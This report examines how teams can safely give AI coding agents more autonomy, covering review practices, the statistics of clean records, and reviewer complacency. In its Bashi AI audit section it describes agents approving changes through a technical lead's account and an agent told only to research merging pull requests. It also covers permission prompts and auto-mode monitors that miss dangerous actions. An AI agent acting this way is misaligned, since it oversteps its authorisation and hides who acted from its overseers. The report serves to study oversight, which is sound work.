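Edward Yang, the PyTorch maintainer who blogs as ezyang, says AI models often write overly defensive code, such as a test for a kind of value that can never occur. When he reviews such code, he could get it fixed by pasting a comment straight into the agent. He comments to the engineer instead, because the engineer either didn't read the code or disagrees with him about which precautions it needs. They may have to discuss a rule that holds across the whole system. Once they agree, the engineer can have the agent correct such code in future without involving Yang.

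Yang adds that AI models have no memory and must work out the system again each time, so the people on the team have to maintain a shared idea of what the system should do. One reader pointed out in reply that teams can now give agents files of written instructions. But people still have to agree on what those files should contain.

With strangers, there may be no lasting relationship to build. In *OSS code review, in the era of LLMs*, Yang advises open-source maintainers to save their attention. If a change has the right idea and needs only mechanical corrections, he says the maintainer should take it over, have an agent finish it and merge it. If the change is confusing, the maintainer should send it back without trying to work out what the contributor meant.

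Review also spreads knowledge. Osmani recalls in *Agentic Code Review* that teams learned how a system fitted together as a side effect of reading each other's changes. Glyph argues in *What Is Code Review For?* that review is a social process whose job is not to catch bugs. That is too strong, because reviewers catch some faults that tests miss. But if review has these other purposes, automatic approval can harm a team in ways that don't show up in its failure rates. The shop's revert rate could stay the same while the number of people who understand the checkout page falls from three to one.

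A team can keep some of the agreement that code review provides without having a person read the code. kurtextrem, a developer who blogs about web engineering, describes a system that approves a low-risk pull request only if a colleague has approved the approach in Slack. The AI checks that the code roughly matches the Slack discussion. This is reportedly faster than code review, and it means at least two people know why the change exists.

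### Whether people should still review routine changes

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that humans shouldn't review every code change because they are unreliable at finding deep errors in logic, whereas an agent can read the surrounding files, the tests and the code's history, then fix a problem and rerun the tests. When agents also write the code, people face more of it than they can read and begin to approve whatever looks right. Human review then delays every change but only appears to check it. Monperrus proposes that a separate agent review each change, with human approval required only for high-risk changes, new designs, and regulated code for which a named person must be legally accountable.

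The point about overload is strong, but the claim that agents can serve every purpose of review is weaker. Monperrus lists awareness of what colleagues are doing as one of those purposes but never explains how agents would provide it. He proposes that agents share knowledge by writing explanations of each change. He accepts that teams may lose informal conversations and suggests pair programming and mentoring to replace them, which would use up some of the time saved.

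Some of his evidence about missed bugs also counts against his argument. It comes from an analysis of reviews at Microsoft, which concluded that reviews were valuable mainly for sharing knowledge and making code easier to maintain. If that is right, an agent that finds more bugs doesn't replace most of what teams get from review.

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, give the fullest account of what a team might lose. They used AI to sort a sample of 3,100 blog posts and Reddit threads about code review, then built a causal theory from what practitioners wrote. In this theory, careful reading makes several people feel they own the code and become better at reviewing it. Hurried reading leaves "comprehension debt", code that the team must maintain but doesn't understand. That makes the next review harder, so people read even less carefully.

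The loop is a plausible hypothesis. The posts record what people believe, some came from companies with products to sell, and AI may have written others. Agarwal and colleagues also looked at public projects on GitHub, where the share of merged agent changes that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, close to the rate for human changes. That suggests growing care, but the reviewer was often the person who had given the agent its task. Agents' changes get more or less independent review than people's depending on whether that person counts as a reviewer or as the author.

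Both sides would focus human attention on risky changes, so they disagree mainly about routine ones. Anthropic's Claude Code team, quoted in Willison (2026), would ask what could go wrong with each change and which check, automated or human, is best suited to catch it. That is a good way to decide how to look for faults, but it leaves out review's role in sharing knowledge and reaching agreement. A team that stops requiring review of routine changes can at least let engineers request it on any pull request they submit, as Vercel did.

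A team could check whether it is losing shared knowledge of its code by asking someone other than the author to explain a recently merged change or fix a small problem in it. If nobody else can, the team should restore review for that kind of work or find another way to share that knowledge.

### Writing the levels down

Once a team has agreed on how much freedom to give the agent, it should write the decision down. Díaz, Gayoso and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering*, suggest setting the level separately for each task class and keeping it as a versioned record. A team could store it as a file alongside the code, so that anyone who wants to change a level has to open a pull request, and colleagues can later see who changed it and why. Their example is a fictional online shop's payment system:

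| Task class | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| Small dependency updates | Work alone, with tests and a security scan as the only checks |
| Ordinary features, such as refunds | Work alone, but ask when the specification is unclear; a person reviews the evidence at the end |
| Anything that touches authentication | Start only after a person approves the plan; a person then reviews each step |

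Months later, the fictional team revises its levels. Dependency updates have caused no incidents for a quarter, while two authentication changes have raised serious questions. The team keeps the authentication rule and loosens the one for dependency updates. Those updates already ran without approval, so it isn't clear what changed, though perhaps the agent could take on larger ones. Díaz and colleagues invented the example to illustrate the idea and don't report how well it works in a real team.

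The main benefit of a written rule is probably that people can object to it before it affects them. If one engineer at the shop merges dependency updates unread and another reads every line, they may not know they differ until something breaks. A proposal to write "no review" next to "dependency updates" would reveal the disagreement at once.

The file also needs an owner. Stark reports that at Ona the platform team runs the approval tool, but the Head of Product Design and Engineering must approve any change to its criteria or to the AI reviewer's instructions. Replacing the AI model counts as a material change to the policy, which is sensible because a new model may have a different fault rate.

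Díaz and colleagues would divide accountability for each change. The person who writes the specification answers for it, the person who directs the agents answers for the workflow, and the reviewer answers for checking the evidence. But some faults fall outside all three responsibilities. When the shop's agent extended the life of password-reset links, login codes became less secure even though the request was correct, the agent followed the process and the tests passed. It is therefore safer to also name one person to answer for the result of each change.

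### The Bashi AI audit

Bashi AI, the startup whose agents submitted approvals through the technical lead's account, makes software that analyses confidential financial documents for lenders. It was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, in which an outside auditor examines how a company protects its customers' data. It planned to show that someone other than the author had approved each change, as evidence of proper change control.

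Manji, the technical lead, ran many Claude Code sessions at once, and one of them reviewed the engineers' pull requests and submitted the approvals. Manji later compared GitHub's records with saved session transcripts. Between 28 September and 16 October 2026, Manji's account approved 86 of the engineers' pull requests, and an agent submitted every approval. Manji had made some of the decisions personally and left others to the agents, but kept no record of which were which.

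From 3 October, the approval rule held for all 263 merges into the main code, not counting automatic dependency updates:

| Account that approved the change | Account that opened it | Merges |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer's | Manji's, used by agents | 185 |
| An engineer's | Another engineer's | 7 |
| Manji's, used by an agent | An engineer's, with signs of agent work | 57 |
| Manji's, used by an agent | An engineer's, with no such signs | 14 |

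The last two rows together cover the 71 merges that only an agent had approved. In 57 of them, an agent had also worked on the change, so what looked like an agreement between two people may have had an agent on both sides. By 16 October, 43 of the 71 had reached production.

Agents were also involved in the other 192 approvals. One of the two engineers had agents read the changes, run the tests and draft the reviews, then checked their findings and decided whether to approve. This engineer usually read a good part of each change but not every line. Both engineers said review was most useful when they tested a change against something outside the code being reviewed. One of them found a test that failed in three of five runs on a local machine, although the automated check had passed.

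GitHub also did not enforce conditions that people attached to their approvals. That engineer approved two changes on the condition that someone first fix a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub recorded both as ordinary approvals, and the changes merged without the fix. A reviewer who has a condition should request changes and approve only after the author has met it.

Written instructions to the agents were no more reliable. In August, an agent told to do research and take no action merged two pull requests, and the team found out only through a routine query. Manji later counted 45 standing corrections that the team had written for its agents. Only three had a technical control behind them, seven had a partial one, and the other 35 had none.

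The approval rule also didn't apply to working branches, which are separate copies of the code. On 14 October, an agent merged seven pull requests into such branches in 58 seconds. Six of those merges relied on approvals of earlier versions, and their tests hadn't started. The agent broke no rule, and an engineer approved the combined change before it entered the main code. But GitHub's history attributes all seven merges to Manji.

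The audit covers one team of three, and Manji directed the agents, chose which incidents to record and managed the two engineers who answered the survey. It therefore can't show how common the problem is.

### Separate identities and named responsibility

Manji mainly recommends giving agents their own accounts and reserving approvals for people. On GitHub, the same permission lets an account open pull requests and submit reviews, so the team must also control whose approvals count. It can require approval from a code owner, GitHub's term for someone responsible for particular files, and list only people as code owners. Agents can then still comment on a change, but their approval won't satisfy the rule.

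This works only if the agents can't act through a person's account or write their own notes that the person agreed. Otherwise, the record proves no more than before. Bashi AI hadn't tested these changes when Manji wrote the paper, three days after the study period ended, and its agents were still using Manji's account.

The team should also say what an approval means. It could mean that the reviewer read every line, or that they checked an agent's findings and accepted the change. Either may be reasonable for a given kind of task, but a colleague who assumes the reviewer read every line when they only checked the findings will trust the approval too much.

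When a rule approves changes automatically, no person decides on each one, so whoever approved the rule has to be responsible for them. If the shop's agent merges a correction to a help page, the record should name the agent's account, the version of the rule that allowed the merge and the rule's owner. If the agent changes the login code, the record should instead show that an engineer approved the change from an account no agent can use.

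## How much clean record justifies raising the ceiling

The fictional payments team loosened its rule for dependency updates after a quarter without incidents. Whether that was wise depends on how many updates the agent made. An agent that breaks something in one update out of 20 would still have about a one-in-five chance of a clean quarter if it made 30 updates, but practically no chance if it made 3,000.

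A team can use a few lines of algebra to calculate which fault rates a clean record rules out. The calculation assumes that every change has the same chance of being faulty and that one fault doesn't make another more likely. Neither assumption is quite true of coding agents, so a team also has to know when to distrust the answer.

### The rule of three

Call the fault rate p. The chance that one change is fine is 1 − p, and the chance that n changes in a row are all fine is (1 − p)^n. The higher the fault rate, the less likely a clean run. The 95% upper limit is the fault rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

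(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np is about 3 and p is about 3/n.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule of three to surgeons who have not yet seen a disastrous complication in a procedure, provided they have treated more than 30 patients. After 100 clean changes, the rule puts the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate at 3% (3 divided by 100), close to the exact limit of 2.95%.

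Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports a pilot of just over 100 AI-approved changes with no reverts. The true revert rate could still be almost 3%. Bates reports no production incidents in 500 approvals at Customer.io, which limits the incident rate to about 0.6%.

### Why small pilots mislead

Vercel's revert rate before automatic approval was 1.7%. At that rate, the chance of 100 clean changes in a row is 0.983^100, or 18%. So Intercom's result would not be very surprising even if its AI-approved changes were no better than the average change at Vercel. If 20 companies ran such a pilot, three or four would see no reverts, and those companies would probably be the most eager to write about it.

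Fixing the number of changes in advance and counting every revert among them is safer than waiting for a clean run. An agent with a 1.7% revert rate will produce 100 clean changes in a row after about 270 changes on average, so a team that restarts its count after every revert and raises the ceiling at 100 will eventually raise it.

A clean period is similarly weak evidence when few changes are merged during it. Meta's RADAR requires 60 days without an incident, but a runbook capped at 10 changes a day can merge at most 600 in that time, so a clean record only puts an upper limit of 0.5% on its incident rate. At 2,000 a day, the total would be 120,000 and the limit 0.0025%. How much the clean period proves therefore depends on the minimum number of merges that Adams and colleagues mention.

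### The Wilson interval

The rule of three applies only when there are no faults at all. The Wilson interval, which E. B. Wilson published in 1927, works for any number. If p̂ is the observed fault rate and z is 1.96 (the usual value for 95% confidence), the two ends of the interval are:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With no faults, the Wilson interval runs from zero to 3.84/(n + 3.84). For Vercel's 671 unreviewed changes, the upper end is 3.84/674.84, or about 0.6%, the figure Phamous and colleagues give. The rule of three gives 0.45%. The Wilson figure is higher mainly because the interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, whereas the rule of three puts all 5% at the top.

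The low-risk changes that people reviewed had 2 reverts in 513, which gives an interval of 0.1% to 1.4%, so the two intervals overlap. If review made no difference, both reverts would be in the reviewed group about 19% of the time.

### What rare harms demand

A team can also use the rule in reverse to work out how many clean changes it needs before it can claim a given limit. The table uses 232 automatic merges a week for Vercel (58% of 400) and 50 a week for the online shop, whose agent may merge ten help-page corrections a day.

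| Limit on the fault rate | Clean changes needed | At 232 a week | At 50 a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 9 days | 6 weeks |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 13 weeks | 60 weeks |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 2.5 years | 11.5 years |

RADAR has reviewed over 25,000 changes in a day, so Meta could collect 30,000 merges within days. The shop will never collect that many, and the model behind its agent will have changed many times before the count gets close. For harms that must be this rare, a small team has to rely on backups, restricted permissions and human review.

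Makers of self-driving cars face an extreme version of this problem. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, cite a calculation that a car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is as safe as the average American driver. They suggest instead estimating how much further the cars can go before the risk of an accident becomes unacceptable. Each safe period then justifies a limited amount of further driving.

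The length of that extension depends heavily on what people believed beforehand. In one example, someone is already 90% sure that a system has no dangerous faults. A clean record then supports about 94% confidence that a future period five times as long will also be clean. Nobody could sensibly be that sure about a coding agent, so a software team can't apply the same multiple to its agent's record.

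In practice, the approach still supports measuring a record in changes rather than months. If the shop has 12 clean weeks at 50 changes a week, its record is 600 changes. If it then raises the cap to 200 a week, the agent can make another 600 in three weeks.

### Two engineers and one record

Unlike the rule of three, Bayesian updating takes into account what the team knew before it began counting. Each engineer starts with a belief about the fault rate, called a prior, and revises it as results come in.

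A convenient prior for a fault rate is the Beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b. An engineer can think of a as a number of imagined faulty changes and b as a number of imagined sound ones. Her estimate of the fault rate is a/(a + b). To update it, she adds the number of real faulty changes to a and the number of real sound changes to b.

Suppose a sceptical engineer starts with a Beta(2, 38) prior, an estimate that 5% of the agent's changes are faulty. A hopeful colleague starts with Beta(1, 199), or 0.5%. The agent then makes 400 changes, of which 4 are faulty. The sceptic now has Beta(6, 434) and an estimate of 6/440, or 1.4%. Her colleague has Beta(5, 595) and an estimate of 5/600, or 0.8%.

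| Record so far | Sceptic's estimate | Hopeful engineer's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No changes | 5.0% | 0.5% |
| 100 changes, 1 faulty | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| 400 changes, 4 faulty | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| 2,000 changes, 20 faulty | 1.1% | 1.0% |

The two engineers' estimates began a factor of ten apart and end up almost the same, because the real changes outnumber the imaginary ones. In the meantime, they may still disagree about whether to raise the ceiling. If the team has agreed that each engineer should vote to raise it only when 95% sure that the rate is below 2%, they will vote differently after 400 changes. The sceptic will vote no because she is 95% sure only that the rate is below 2.4%, while her colleague will vote yes because he is 95% sure that it is below 1.5%. After 2,000 changes, both will vote yes.

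*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) stresses that this is a different kind of confidence from that in the rule of three. The sceptic's 95% is the probability that the fault rate is low, given her prior and the record. Under the rule of three, 95% confidence means only that a clean run would be unlikely if the fault rate were above the limit.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues against choosing a deliberately pessimistic prior, on the grounds that it is "better to be candid than conservative". Cautious figures can lead to bad decisions when used in later calculations. Suppose a new agent has made 30 clean changes, so the upper limit on its fault rate is 10%, while the old agent has a measured fault rate of 2% over several thousand changes. A team that treats the 10% as an estimate will keep the old agent and may never learn that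 the new one is better. The upper limit is useful for deciding how much risk to accept, but it is a poor estimate of the actual fault rate.

### When the arithmetic fails

A calculated limit applies only to the kind of change the team counted, though part of the record can sometimes carry over to other kinds. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving car that has a clean winter record and now has to drive in summer. If an assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 clean winter scenarios are worth about 120 summer ones. Carrying over the record this way requires good reason to think the new conditions are no worse. A team that raises its ceiling to include riskier changes expects them to be worse, so it should count from zero.

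The limit will also be too low if several changes can fail for the same reason. Suppose the shop's engineers make 15 requests, and for each one the agent makes the same correction on 20 pages. That gives 300 clean changes and an apparent limit of 1%. But if the agent misunderstood a request, it would get all 20 pages wrong, so the team has seen only 15 independent trials, for which the limit is 18%.

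In tests, coding agents' failures cluster on the same tasks. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten agents 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests, each chain drawn from the history of a real project. On the first attempt, all ten agents succeeded at 16% of the chains, and all ten failed at another 16%. If the agents had failed independently, fewer than one chain would have fallen into either group. Having a second agent check the work is therefore weaker confirmation than it seems.

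In the same study, an agent's fault rate also depended on the code it started from. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 96.5% of requests when all the earlier ones had worked, but on only 78.1% when three or more had failed. A team about to stop reviewing collected its agent's record while people were catching mistakes and keeping the code sound. Without review, missed mistakes will build up, and the agent may do worse than it did in the trial. The effect may be smaller in a real team, because the agents in this test had no memory of earlier requests and no colleagues to notice problems. The team still has reason to check merged changes after raising the ceiling.

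Recent changes haven't had time to fail, so if faults at the shop can take four weeks to surface, the count should include only changes at least that old. After eight weeks at 50 a week, the agent has merged 400 changes but only 200 qualify, so the upper limit on the fault rate is 1.5%, not 0.75%. Some faults never surface. In the chains, agents eventually repaired only 14% to 33% of the tests that failed. If a team finds one in three of its agent's faults, 300 changes with no known fault put the upper limit on the true fault rate at 3%, not 1%.

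A fault count also doesn't measure how much harm each fault does, so it is better to set a separate limit for each kind of harm.

### How much of the record survives a new model

Alenezi points out in *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) that a provider may update the model underneath an agent. The team should therefore note the model version with every merge. Otherwise it may unknowingly add up the results of two different agents.

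A new model is usually better on average, but it can still fail at tasks the old one handled. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) calls these failures negative flips. In one test problem, n cars drive one way and n drive the other, and the model has to count the collisions. Qwen2.5 correctly answered n × n, but its successor, Qwen3, gave a formula for the number of pairs within a single group.

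Sheng and Lu compared five pairs of successive models on two sets of short programming problems. In every case, the new model failed at least 5% of the problems that the old one had solved. They tested small open models on one attempt each, so the figure probably overstates the problem for the best current agents. They found no single warning sign that reliably predicted which answers would flip, so a team can't simply pick out the tasks that got worse and review only those.

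*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows that using the old model's record as a prior for the new one is too optimistic, even when the team is certain that the new one is better. As a simplified example, suppose the old agent's fault rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%. The new agent is certainly no worse, with a rate of 0.1% in the first case and 1% in the second. It then makes 100 clean changes. If the team uses the old agent's possible rates as the prior, those changes nearly rule out the higher rate, and the expected fault rate falls to about 0.1%. With the new agent's possible rates, 1% remains plausible, and the expected fault rate is about 0.36%.

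The new agent's bad case was 1%, which 100 clean changes can't rule out, so the correct estimate is about 0.36%. If the team instead starts from its beliefs about the old agent, whose bad case was 10%, the same clean run nearly rules out the bad case, and the estimate falls to 0.1%, less than a third of the correct figure.

For a small team, the simplest defensible choice is to keep none of the old count. The exchange of 1,000 old scenarios for 120 new ones isn't a guide to how much to keep, because the car's software stayed the same in that example, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. Starting from zero takes less extra work than it seems to. If the shop had 600 clean changes and gave them one-tenth credit, it would need 240 new ones for a 1% limit instead of 300.

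The team can shorten the wait by testing the new model on old requests with known correct results. If none of 150 such requests flips, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 2% on the flip rate for that kind of work. What the team has learned about its own processes, such as how long a revert takes, also still applies after the model changes.

### A written rule for one task class

Suppose the team wants to raise its cap on help-page corrections from 10 a day to 40. It can tolerate a 1% fault rate, which at the new cap would mean about two wrong corrections a week. An engineer already reads the merged changes every week, so the team will find most of them.

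Demanding a perfect record would be a mistake, because an agent with a true fault rate of 0.2% is good enough but would get through 300 changes without a fault only 55% of the time. A team can extend the rule of three to allow for a few faults by replacing the 3 with about 4.75 for one fault, 6.3 for two and 7.8 for three. To show a rate below 1% with one fault allowed, the team needs 475 changes.

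| | The shop's rule |
|---|---|
| Task class | Changes that edit only help pages |
| Proposed ceiling | 40 automatic merges a day, up from 10 |
| What to count | The next 475 requests, counting each request once however many pages it changes |
| What is a fault | Anything an engineer reverts or corrects as wrong within 28 days of merging |
| Raise the ceiling | No more than one fault |
| Keep the ceiling | Two or more faults; begin a new count only after fixing a cause |
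| Refuse, whatever the count | Any change that exposes customer data or stops customers from buying |
| If the model changes | Start again from zero |

At 50 requests a week, reaching the required count takes nine and a half weeks, and any faults in the last changes take another four weeks to appear. An agent with a fault rate of 0.2% would pass about 75% of the time, one with a rate of 1% about 5% of the time, and one with a rate of 2% less than 0.1% of the time.

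The team should choose the number of changes before it starts. If it checked the results after 300, 475, 630 and 780 changes and raised the ceiling at the first acceptable one, an agent with a 1% fault rate would pass about 10% of the time, twice as often as intended. For login code, the team might want a fault rate limit of 0.1%. Testing for that would take 4,750 changes and almost two years, so the team would do better to keep reviewing changes to that code.

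### The gates proposed in Soei

*Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026), a paper by two Intel researchers, proposes a more general scheme. It defines five levels of autonomy and the evidence an agent needs for each. An agent earns a level for one class of task at a time. The paper's prototype, also called Soei, records what coding agents do and separates an agent's claim to have finished from evidence that the work was checked.

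| Level | What the agent may do | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Suggest code | None |
| L1 | Edit files in a workspace | An accurate record of which edits succeeded, and a report of how often work comes back unchecked |
| L2 | Hand back edits without step-by-step approval | Every claim of completion verified or flagged, few unchecked edits, no leaked credentials |
| L3 | Run several sessions or agents that build on each other's work | A traceable history for every hand-off, and at least 95% of completion claims verified on a set of reference tasks |
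| L4 | Merge and deploy within a policy | A signed record of each change's origin, results tested against known answers, a log that can be replayed, and automatic loss of the level if results get worse |

In 45 of one developer's sessions, about 23% of the episodes in which an agent edited code ended with no independent check after the last edit. Only 42% of the to-do items that agents marked complete after editing had been verified, well below the 95% proposed for L3.

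These gates mostly test whether evidence exists for each change, while the shop's rule tests how often changes turn out to be wrong. A team needs both, because "verified" in Soei means that a check ran after the last edit, and the prototype doesn't record whether the check passed. Khan and Kumar K S don't say how many tasks the 95% target must cover. An agent that verified 19 out of 20 claims would meet it, but the Wilson interval for that result runs from 76% to 99%.

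The levels and targets are proposals, and nobody has yet tested whether agents that pass the gates cause fewer faults. The shop could easily improve its rule by borrowing one idea from them and counting a change towards the 475 only if an automated check ran and passed after the agent's last edit.

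## Keeping human checks attentive as confidence grows

The online shop's rule for help pages relies on an engineer who reads the merged changes every week. Suppose the agent has met the rule's conditions, its true fault rate is 0.2%, and it now merges 200 corrections a week. The engineer will read about 500 changes for every mistake she finds. At two minutes each, that takes nearly 17 hours, so she begins to skim.

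This may be reasonable for help pages, but it also affects the agent's record. If she stops noticing faults, the known fault rate drops to zero, and the team may conclude that the agent has improved and raise the ceiling again. To avoid this, the team has to find out how closely people are still checking, which it can't learn from the number of faults they find.

### Why attention fades

Automation complacency is monitoring a machine too loosely because it seems to be working. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, gave the first experimental evidence of its effect on performance. In their flight simulation, 40 people steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched for system malfunctions, and they had to notice any malfunction it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some people and switched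 between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine noticed substantially fewer of its failures than the others did.

When monitoring was the only task, people caught the failures very efficiently with either kind of routine. They had trouble when other work competed for their attention, as it does for an engineer who approves an agent's commands while writing something else.

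Rare faults are also easy to miss when looking for them is a person's only task. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which people searching pictures for a target missed 7% of targets when 50% of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Training doesn't remove the effect, since radiologists and airport screeners show it too, as Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) note in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Reading code for its meaning differs from searching a picture, so a team shouldn't expect the same percentages.

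In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 participants complete Python tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code that visibly failed, and sometimes code with a hidden defect that passed the automated checks. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident, either because they ran general checks that couldn't expose the defect or because they saw evidence of it and misread it.

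Before that experiment, the researchers interviewed 12 regular users of AI. Some said they deliberately checked less when little was at stake. Others didn't realise they had stopped checking until something went wrong, such as an AI citing an article that didn't exist. So a manager can't rely on reviewers to report that their attention is slipping.

### How well people read permission prompts

An agent may ask permission dozens of times before it submits one pull request, so permission prompts severely test people's attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, whom the company paid through a research vendor. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it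 did no harm.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which an AI model judges each command in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands.

The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with people growing complacent as they see more harmless prompts. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomly chose when each tester would see the command. If the testers who reached 50 prompts were mostly fast clickers, they might have approved it at any point. Fatigue also can't explain why about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command when they had seen few prompts, so shorter sessions would not be enough to fix the problem.

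Anthropic sells Claude Code and used the study to justify making auto mode the default on most of its plans. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no code of their own to lose, so an engineer whose customer database was at risk would probably check more carefully. On the other hand, the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and the command was meant to be obvious. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate for any particular team, but the true figure would have to be several times higher for permission prompts to offer much protection.

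Some evidence also comes from real work. Anthropic had a model grade sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. It found a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions where people approved each action, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. People chose which mode to use, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Because the study covered only flagged sessions, the figures also don't show how common such harm is among all sessions.

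Auto mode's advantage also depends on how carefully the person would have reviewed requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier engineering post, reports that auto mode missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted inside the company. Anthropic concedes that auto mode may be worse for someone who reads every request carefully, and it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

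Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. The 97% is weak evidence of carelessness on its own, because most prompts are for harmless commands and even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. The contrast suggests that users think more about plans, though they may also reject a plan because they want something different. An engineer sees a plan once, while she has the task in mind, and it describes what the agent intends in plain language that she can question, whereas a prompt usually interrupts her with a line of code.

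That line may not give the user enough information to decide. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a set-up script. The request looks routine, but the prompt shows only the script's name, and the script could do anything. Of 290 reports about agents and users' files, the paper found that user review was a factor in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. People who face hundreds of such prompts have a good reason to turn them off, and experienced users do so more often. Those who leave them on may keep approving out of habit, fatigue or the need to keep working, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026).

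### Careful reviewers who wave commands through

*From Delegation to Action Approval* surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about both code review and permission prompts. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of everyone else. The difference is small enough to be chance.

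An agent's command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code, so an engineer who reads the finished pull request line by line won't see it. Only 20% of the developers logged or audited what their agents did.

The 61% figure may overstate how reckless reviewers are, because the survey asked about seven types of action and counted anyone who often gave quick approval to at least one. Approving a familiar, harmless command at a glance is sensible. But 21% of all respondents often gave quick approval to requests to read passwords and other sensitive files, which is harder to defend.

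Knowing about the danger didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without a close look, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more actions. Managers probably won't reduce careless approvals by circulating frightening examples.

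Developers who inspected line-by-line code diffs were more careful about four types of action, including destructive commands. They may be more careful in general, or seeing exactly what will change may help them pay attention.

Developers in the survey also said what would make them give agents more autonomy. Of the 175 who answered, 66% asked for more reliable work, and 59% asked for agents that work within limits, show what they are doing, or make changes that people can undo. Limits on what an agent can reach work even when the engineer isn't paying attention, and being able to undo changes lets her fix a mistake she notices later.

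### Whether agents have made code review laxer

Pull requests give reviewers more to look at and more time to do it, but Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, found signs that scrutiny still declines. They studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests in open-source projects. Approvals rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of people's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth. (The rates are low partly because many reviews only leave comments.) Over the same span, comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human pull requests in the same projects fell during the period, so the rise wasn't simply due to reviewers becoming more lenient overall.

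Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than well-founded trust does, because reviewers who approved more also commented less. That argument is weak because reviewers also comment less when they find less wrong, so better code would produce the same pattern. All the main agents received updates during the study that may have improved their code, and the researchers had no measure of code quality to rule this out.

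Awan (2026) used the same collection of agent pull requests but reached a different conclusion. The study compared 669 developers in 103 projects before and after agents arrived, with 228 developers from projects without agent activity as controls. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive in both groups, so Awan attributes the changes to wider trends in software development. Where agents arrived, developers also wrote pull request descriptions that were 76.8% longer and did somewhat more testing, which doesn't suggest they had stopped making an effort.

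Awan's study is the better guide to whether agents cause lax review because it has a control group. Without one, the agents would have appeared to be the cause. However, developers in the control projects may have used AI without leaving a public trace, which would hide part of any effect. Awan also studied how developers' reviewing changed overall, whereas Yu and colleagues followed only their reviews of agents' work. Reviewers could therefore have grown used to agents' code in particular without a visible change in Awan's results.

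Neither study counted the faults that reviewers missed. If reviews have become more permissive everywhere, the shop's may have too, and a hurried reviewer will miss the login fault whatever caused the hurry. The cause matters more for the remedy, because rules that apply only to agents won't solve the problem if the shop's engineers are also rushing through each other's code.

Many teams have no way of telling whether their reviews work. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers. The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and benefits from the impression that human reviewers can't cope. 82% of respondents said developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code before merging it, but 58% said they understood the intent of such code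 but not every detail, and 68% said reviewers didn't consistently know which changes needed closer scrutiny. Only 22% said their organisation tracked the defects that reached production.

### Asking people less often

If people approve 97 prompts in 100, the obvious remedy is to stop asking them about most of the actions they would approve. Suppose an agent attempts 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. With the error rates in Anthropic's earlier post, an automatic checker would flag 8 of the 10 dangerous actions and about 40 harmless ones. For a person who reviewed only those 48, about one action in six would be dangerous instead of one in a thousand, and they would have far more time for each decision.

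The other two dangerous actions would go ahead without anyone seeing them, so a checker can't replace firm limits on what the agent's account may do.

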